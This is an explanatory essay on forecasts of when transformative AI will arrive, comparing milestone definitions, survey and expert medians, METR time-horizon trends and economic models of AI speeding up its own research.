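# Timelines for transformative AI, and why some forecasters place it in the 2050s or later

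## What is being forecast, and how a date is stated

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasts of when it will arrive are called AI timelines, and they differ by decades. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), the forecaster Ege Erdil compared two of them. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought perhaps two or three years remained before AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything, while the economist William Nordhaus thought more than 100 might remain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050.

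Part of that gap comes from disagreement about AI itself. The rest arises because people are dating different events and reducing a wide range of possible dates to a single year.

### Where the term comes from

Holden Karnofsky coined this use of "transformative" at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. The organisation was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority and wanted a term for the kind of AI that would matter most. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) first defines transformative AI roughly, as AI that brings on a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

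That leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added three more concrete descriptions, any one of which is enough. AI might perform every function of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives the transition. It might do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of human workers. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might drive the change directly. A system could qualify without the full range of human abilities, for example if it greatly sped up science but did everything else badly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower idea, meaning AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work.

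Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people confused the comparison to the Industrial Revolution with the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk, which usually means something much smaller. Muehlhauser's earlier charts of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history show a far larger change after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

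Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), quantified the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. The economy grew by roughly 0.1% a year before it and roughly 1% a year after, Cotra explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*. With growth now at 2 to 3% a year, a similar tenfold acceleration from transformative AI would raise it to 20 or 30%. Tom Davidson, also writing for Open Philanthropy, set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year, a rate at which world output doubles every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. *Explosive growth from AI automation* adds a requirement in its 2023 definition that output exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a crash does not count.

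### Five events that people date

Most forecasters date an event that is easier to check than "a change like the Industrial Revolution". These events range in scale from one inside a single company to one in the world economy.

The automation of AI research comes earliest. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counts it as achieved if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra admits is arbitrary. A much lower bar, adequacy, requires only that AI make some headway with no people at all. At parity, losing the AIs would hurt progress more than losing the people, and at supremacy the work would go faster without the people. Cotra warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the time to a forecaster's median date if that date is only a few years away.

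The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a date for a still earlier step, the Automated Coder. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The project estimates this date using the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. The research organisation METR measures time horizons on software tasks, usually at 50% or 80% success.

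AGI for non-physical work is a broader target. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Full automation of remote work is the point at which AI can do every job that a person can do entirely from a computer. *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written debate between Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, used a threshold of 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. This could be harder or easier to reach than the panel's AGI, because the AI must also do the last tenth of the tasks but need not beat the best tenth of professionals.

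Automating all jobs includes automating physical work, which requires robots. Some forecasters go further and ask when AI could run and expand its own mines, factories and power plants if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thought this more likely than not within 10 years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a median of 50 years. Lee also thought a weaker version, in which AI makes all the high-level decisions for a society and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work on its instructions, could come a decade or more sooner.

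A specified jump in economic growth is usually the hardest target to reach, because capable AI alone does not produce it. Firms also have to use the AI, and the rest of the economy has to keep up.

| Target | Does it include physical work? | Does the AI have to be in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of AI research | No | No; ability inside one company is enough |
| AGI for non-physical work | No | It has to be on sale at a tolerable price |
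| Full automation of remote work | No | No; ability is enough |
| Automation of all jobs | Yes | No, in the usual survey wording |
| Growth of 30% a year | In practice, yes | Yes, across the world economy |

### The date of the ability and the date of the effects

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates three dates: when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it reaches widely used products; and when its effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first date and economists the third, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Some forecasts instead give the date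 by which the impact is more or less locked in, even if the world has not yet felt it. Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that Open Philanthropy meant this when it gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036.

One person can give very different dates for two milestones without contradiction. For example, a forecaster might give even odds that AI will be able to do all remote work by 2035, and two-in-three odds by 2045. The forecaster sees a 75% chance that this ability will lead to economic growth of 30% a year. If it does, they expect the growth to come 15 years later, after robots and power plants are built and laws and habits adjust. The chance of such growth by 2060 is then two-thirds times three-quarters, or 50%. The forecaster's median date is therefore 2035 for remote work and 2060 for growth. Of the 25 years between them, 15 come from the delay and 10 from doubt about whether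 the growth will happen.

Some forecasters expect AI capable of driving rapid economic growth to arrive before the growth itself. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil's conversation partner gave a median of 10 to 15 years, or maybe less, for AI capable of driving 30% growth. He was only 70 to 80% sure that the growth would follow, so he put it about 20 years away or slightly more. Erdil's median for full automation of remote work was about 2045 as of 2025, while the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives 2055 to 2060 for US growth above 5%.

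Small differences in wording can shift a forecast by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. The two events are nearly identical, and the surveyors told people to think about feasibility, not adoption. Yet Sarma and colleagues report that the median was 2047 for "every task" and 2116 for "any occupation". A researcher at Convergence Analysis suspected, plausibly, that the label on the occupation question, "full automation of labour", made people think of machines already at work in the economy. Many respondents may also have had no settled view and based their answers on the phrasing.

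Forecasters still disagree when they are predicting the same event. The three forecasters in the 2023 debate all answered the question about 99% of remote jobs, and Habryka and colleagues recorded medians of 4, 13 and 40 years.

### Reading a spread of probability

A forecaster who says "2035" normally has a range of years in mind, with some probability on each. The philosopher Toby Ord built an argument on this point in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), using the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, to show what a single year leaves out.

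Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. The 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance that arrival comes before it and a 10% chance that it comes after.

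Some medians are also conditional. The expert panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Another useful figure is the hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The same idea works for longer periods. Kokotajlo puts 28% on the current US presidential term and 35% on the next one. If the current term ends without such AI, only 72% of the probability remains, so the chance for the next term becomes 35 out of 72, or about 49%.

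Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, a much smaller change than a tenfold jump in growth. Ord's own spread is wider, with a median of 2038, an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, and about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years.

The lopsided shape, with a hump in the near future and a long tail to the right, is typical of these forecasts. It results partly from arithmetic. If the yearly chance of arrival stayed at 5.6%, the cumulative chance would reach 10% in under two years and 50% in 12, but 90% only after 40, because each year's 5.6% applies only to the shrinking probability that arrival hasn't happened yet.

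Ord's forecast has a much longer tail than that, so the yearly chance it implies has to fall eventually. A 10% chance over the first three years is about 3.5% a year. Reaching 50% by 2038 then requires about 6% a year. After that, the chance averages under 2% a year for almost nine decades.

One reason it would fall is the supply of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, expects the AI industry to be taking a huge share of the world's new chips and memory by 2030. From then on the industry could no longer grow by diverting them from phones and games, and progress might slow. The AI Futures Project points out about its own model that when progress is slower, the same uncertainty about how much is left to do covers more calendar years.

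Erdil gave another reason in the 2023 debate, which was that the forecasting method itself may be wrong. Erdil put even odds on a model based on compute growth turning out, in 30 years' hindsight, to have captured all or most of what mattered. If it had not, Erdil saw no other clear path to AGI and would fall back on the longer timescales that suit a technology nobody has a concrete plan for building. Combining the two cases gives the forecast a long tail. Each year without AGI also makes the slow case more likely, which further lowers the yearly chance of AGI.

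Ord thinks that stating a forecast as a single year does practical harm. Most people who hear "four years" will understand something like three to five, when Kokotajlo means a 10% chance within one year and a 10% chance of more than 25. If the named year passes without transformative AI, they stop trusting the forecaster. Ord expects some of this in 2027, since many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction although its authors meant it as an illustration. A single year also distorts plans. Ord reckons that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, so someone who believed "four years" would never start writing one, even though a one-in-five chance of transformative AI by then would still leave the project with 80% of its expected value.

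Ord also thinks some of the disagreement over timelines is between people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. If one person says AI could transform the world within a few years and another says 10 to 20 years is more likely, both are correct by Ord's numbers.

The wider claim is that everyone's forecast should be broad, because well-informed people disagree and nobody can be sure it is the others who are wrong. That is a good argument against a narrow forecast, but it gives little help in choosing between two wide ones. Almost any outcome would fit an interval of 3 to 100 years. The probability assigned to the next few years matters more to anyone making a decision now, and the two forecasters are far apart on it, even allowing for their somewhat different targets. Kokotajlo gives 28% by January 2029, and Ord gives about 10% by roughly the same date.

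## The published estimates and why they lie so far apart

Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), which he co-wrote, gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Ord quoted 28% for a similar target over the longer period up to January 2029. The co-authors also now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, meaning AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only even odds of happening before 2029.

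Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up coming from AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. Either the new evidence was unusually strong or the old forecast was too narrow, and probably both. In setting their dates, they also assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

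### The current estimates

Heads of AI companies have been giving dates in this range for longer. Ord's essay for Forethought quotes Amodei as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and a month later that it would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Anthropic as a company predicted powerful AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, put the chance of that at about 6%.

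The forecasting site Metaculus combines nearly 2,000 forecasters' answers to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question opened in January 2020. To count, a system has to meet four conditions, including passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answering questions well across many fields, and having general robotic ability. In late October 2025 the median was June 2033, with half the probability between October 2028 and June 2045. By mid-March 2026 the median had moved to September 2032, according to a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

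The careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks this definition is too strict in one way and too loose in another. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so AI could be able to do most remote jobs before it meets the robot condition. Its *Shrinking AGI timelines* also points out that the four conditions don't include working on a long project or having a new scientific idea, so a system might meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

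In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees by what year there would be a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical work. Among the 59 who answered, the median was 2033 and the latest date was 2045. Forty-eight respondents also gave a year for a 25% chance, and the median was 2030.

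Few economists have published a date that belongs beside these. Nordhaus's "more than 100 years" marks the far end.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Target | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January and February 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 ("most likely") | Almost certainly by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | Simple extrapolations run from July 2027 to mid-2028 |
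| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | No single year | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | March 2026 | Four tests, including robotics | September 2032 | 25% by 2029, as of February 2026 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to do over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 | Middle half of answers, 2031 to 2036 |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | AI able to take over the world, and doubling the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
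| Ege Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 | Long tail |
| AI Impacts survey | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 25% by the early 2030s |
| Expert panel's superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% chance before 2100 |
| Expert panel's experts | April to May 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100; about 2057 otherwise | 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if before 2100 |
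| AI Impacts survey | Autumn 2023 | Machines could do any occupation | 2116 | 20% by 2079 |
| William Nordhaus, economist | Cited in 2025 | AI surpassing almost all humans, in Erdil's comparison | More than 100 years away | None given |

The last column mixes two kinds of spread. Ord's interval describes one person's uncertainty. The safety leaders' range covers 59 people's medians and leaves out how unsure each of them was, so its narrowness shows only that they agree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

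### The expert panel of 2026

The institute surveys more than 300 experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and to 1,400 members of the public. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The target was the panel's 90th-percentile standard for AGI in non-physical work, measured against how professionals performed in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The dates therefore include however long the panel takes to be convinced after such a system exists. A footnote to the announcement describes the target differently, as a system that beats top human performance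 on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version requires better performance, but on a smaller share of the tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year on the same condition was 2047.

To remove the condition, multiply:

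chance by a given year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year, if before 2100

- By 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The unconditional median is the year in which the unconditional chance reaches 50%. The conditional chance must then be 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. If the chance rises in a straight line between those dates, the median falls near 2057. If the superforecasters' answers have a similar spread, their median falls in the mid-2050s.

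The 2057 estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers, and the expert who gave the middle probability is probably not the one who gave the middle year. Converting each expert's answers before taking the median would be a better method, and it could give a date some years earlier or later.

The converted figures also imply a yearly chance of arrival of about 1.7% from now until 2039, then 2.6% until 2050 and 2.7% until 2065. Unlike Ord's forecast, the panel's has no peak in the early 2030s, so the two differ in shape as well as in median.

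Another result from the same wave is somewhat at odds with a median of 2057. The institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI covers anything comparable to the agricultural revolution, so this implies about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040, compared with 20% for AGI by 2039.

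Part of the difference may arise because a few very high answers can raise an average without moving the median. But the two targets also differ, since AI could fall short of the best tenth of professionals in some occupations and still change the world as much as farming did. The panel's AGI date may therefore be a poor guide to when it expects transformative AI.

The experts had also raised their estimate of AI's impact since the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most individuals (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer.

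The panel's short-range forecasts soon began to look too low. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is only weak evidence about 2050, but the panel answered six months before METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic, and a new wave of the survey could well give earlier dates.

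### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI venues, a much larger group than the panel. In autumn 2023, 2,778 of them responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and six co-authors, reports the results. It appeared in a journal only in October 2025, so citing it as a 2025 forecast misdates opinions given about a year after ChatGPT's release. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the latest large survey of its kind.

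Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the median for "every task" moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for "any occupation" moved from 2164 to 2116. The gap between the two medians shrank from 104 years to 69.

80,000 Hours objects that an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Respondents may have imagined that machines would do everything better but people would still work in jobs such as the priesthood because others prefer a human, or they may not have thought carefully about the question. Their answers about one job support the second explanation. The median respondent gave a 25% chance that machines would do every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. These answers are inconsistent, because a machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks.

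It is hard to know which to trust. Researchers know their own job best, but they may also think it is harder to automate than other people's. The 13-year shift between waves is better evidence than either date, because AI Impacts asked similar people much the same question both times, and many of the same confusions would have affected both answers.

### Why the dates differ

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2116 exists because the first date is for automating research inside an AI company and the second is for automating every occupation. But forecasters also disagree about how much time will separate such milestones. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to speed up its own development, so they place the automation of AI research and of all white-collar work close together. One respondent to the safety leaders' survey thought that leaving out physical jobs would bring the date forward by only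 one to three years. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own progress, or expects robots to take decades, will place the same milestones much further apart.

Differences in definition are unlikely to explain the full 24-year gap between the safety leaders' median of 2033 and the expert panel's 2057. The safety leaders' target is harder in one respect, because it includes physical work, which the panel's definition leaves out. The panel's definition is stricter in other ways, because it requires AI to handle every non-physical occupation and sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional.

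Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same definition differently can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Readers can also misinterpret the answers. In its first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked experts what percentage of panellists would eventually pick each as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but an expert who felt certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have given the same answer.

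Estimates also depend on who is asked. The safety leaders' agreement on the early 2030s is partly a result of who attended their summit. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to make a career of AI safety than those who think it is distant, and some people who worry about present-day harms call themselves AI ethicists and would never attend such a summit. Metaculus seems to attract forecasters who are unusually interested in AI. Company leaders are optimistic about their own technology and have money to raise, but they also see the next generation of systems before anyone else.

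Selection can also push dates later. As 80,000 Hours notes, a researcher can publish for years on one type of algorithm without studying trends across the field, and those who think AGI is close may be more inclined to join companies that publish less. Superforecasters often know little about AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters who used Metaculus's definition gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts accounts for some of that gap, so selection can't explain all of it. By 2026, however, the panel's superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than its experts.

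A group's bias doesn't prove that its forecasts are wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Company leaders had the most obvious reason to exaggerate, but their forecasts were only a little too optimistic. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most.

Even without all of this, a large disagreement remains. The clearest evidence comes from three colleagues at the AI Futures Project who used the same model to forecast the same event. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when the project's coding milestone, the Automated Coder, would be reached in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They nearly agreed on the date by which there was a 10% chance of reaching it, which was January 2027 for two of them and June 2027 for the third.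 Their medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Kokotajlo put the 90% date at April 2030, Halstead at January 2050 and Lifland at October 2070.

A simplified version of their model shows how such gaps arise. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

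Now suppose that uplift was 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in a study that it thinks underestimated the effect, and that each doubling takes ten months. Going from 0.2 to 19 takes between six and seven doublings, which moves the date to early 2032. Changing these two unsettled measurements delays the date by almost four years, even if the trend continues.

Over longer periods, forecasters disagree about how the world works, and better measurements of today's AI would only partly settle that disagreement. Sarma and colleagues trace it to whether scaling up current methods is enough, how quickly new abilities change the economy, and how fast AI improves once it contributes to its own research. Amodei's forecast of 2027 and Erdil's of 2045 rest largely on different answers to those questions, so a shared definition would not reconcile them.

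## The case for arrival by the early 2030s

The forecasters with the earliest dates point out that AI has been completing longer and longer tasks since 2019, and that AI companies now use it to build its successors. They argue that if AI takes over most AI research, decades of progress could happen in a few years.

### The trend in time horizons

To measure a time horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks. It defines each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. METR then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

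People often misread the result. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code would be quicker, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do an employee's day of work.

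METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Growth has since sped up. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March it was already about 12 hours, as Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

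These measurements were becoming unreliable because METR had too few tasks that were hard for the newest models. The 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR therefore added much longer tasks and published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold on the older trend.

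A simple extrapolation shows why this trend persuades people. A working week is about 40 hours and a working year about 2,000, a difference of between five and six doublings. AI would reach tasks that take a working year in mid-2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in early 2030 at the old rate of seven months. The case for the early 2030s therefore doesn't depend on the recent speed-up lasting.

The faster pace may well not last. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, attributes it to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies had been using very little compute for this training and could increase the amount quickly, but not for long, so the post predicted slower growth from 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no slowdown yet.

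The growth rate is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although some times come from only a few attempts and others are guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for those errors and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

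Doublings of AI time horizons may not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive but does little to undermine the recent trend, because above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length.

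### Mathematics as a precedent

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel (2026) explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that mathematics did much to change his mind.

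In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they began to solve open research problems. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Most of this roughly three-year improvement came in the last year.

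Patel argues that mathematics was easy to automate because success is easy to check, and that AI research could be automated for the same reason. A computer can verify a proof, and a training run shows whether a new algorithm improves a model. An AI can therefore try huge numbers of ideas and keep those that work.

Ord has objected that AI is learning to prove things but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a list of settled conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new ideas. An AI company mainly wants methods that work, even if nobody knows why. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models,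 published in 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, was already familiar, and one AI researcher has told Patel that people could have put the pieces together two years earlier. An AI that persistently combined known ideas might have done so.

A weakness of the comparison is that testing a proof takes almost no computing power, while testing an idea about how to train a large model can take thousands of chips for weeks. AI companies have a limited number of chips, and this limit is central to the dispute over what happens once AI does the research.

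### The software feedback loop

Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model, or run more copies of an existing one, on the same chips. If those models do AI research, they find still better algorithms, which let the same chips support more research. This software feedback loop could in principle speed up progress without any new chips.

But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Which effect is stronger depends on what economists call the return to research, or *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

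Suppose that *r* is 2 and that AI does all the research. Each doubling of efficiency then requires about 1.4 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI researchers are now twice as productive, so the doubling takes only 71% as long as the previous one. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling requires four times as much new research, so it takes twice as long as the previous one even though the researchers are twice as productive.

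These calculations assume that doubling efficiency doubles the research effort. If researchers also need chips for experiments, a fixed stock of chips limits their progress. In a simple model where researchers and chips matter equally, doubling the AI workforce multiplies research effort by only 1.4, and *r* has to exceed 2 before progress accelerates. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of computing and nothing can replace it, extra researchers add nothing, and the feedback loop fades however high *r* is.

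| Case | First doubling of efficiency | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5, chips no obstacle | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| *r* = 1, chips no obstacle | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| *r* = 2, chips no obstacle | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| *r* = 2, researchers and chips equally important | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| *r* = 2, chips alone set the pace | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |

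Nobody knows *r* well. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that under steady growth, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. They cite estimates that efficiency grows threefold a year for the main stage of training, and by 3.5 or 10 times for the whole process. Staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. If staff get a third of the weight, roughly their share of the cost of training a model, research effort has grown about threefold a year. These figures put *r* at 1.0, 1.1 or 2.1, depending on which estimate of efficiency is right.

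That range runs from steady growth to rapid acceleration if chips are no obstacle, but if researchers and chips matter equally, only the highest figure passes the threshold, and barely. The answer depends on how far research effort can replace chips, and the evidence on this is poor. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

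A more direct approach is to estimate how much each improvement in AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. They calculated that progress would accelerate on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them implied a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. By that estimate, the feedback loop between AI progress and AI research was about three-fifths as strong as it needed to be in September 2026, though it was getting stronger.

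A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At a strength of 0.6, each unit of software progress from new staff and chips leads to another 0.6 from AI, then another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 units. As long as companies keep adding staff and chips, software progress would eventually settle at about two and a half times the rate it would have without help from AI.

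### Evidence from inside the companies

The best evidence that the loop is already operating comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

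METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes scores for unreleased models. Since October 2025, those scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. METR found that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

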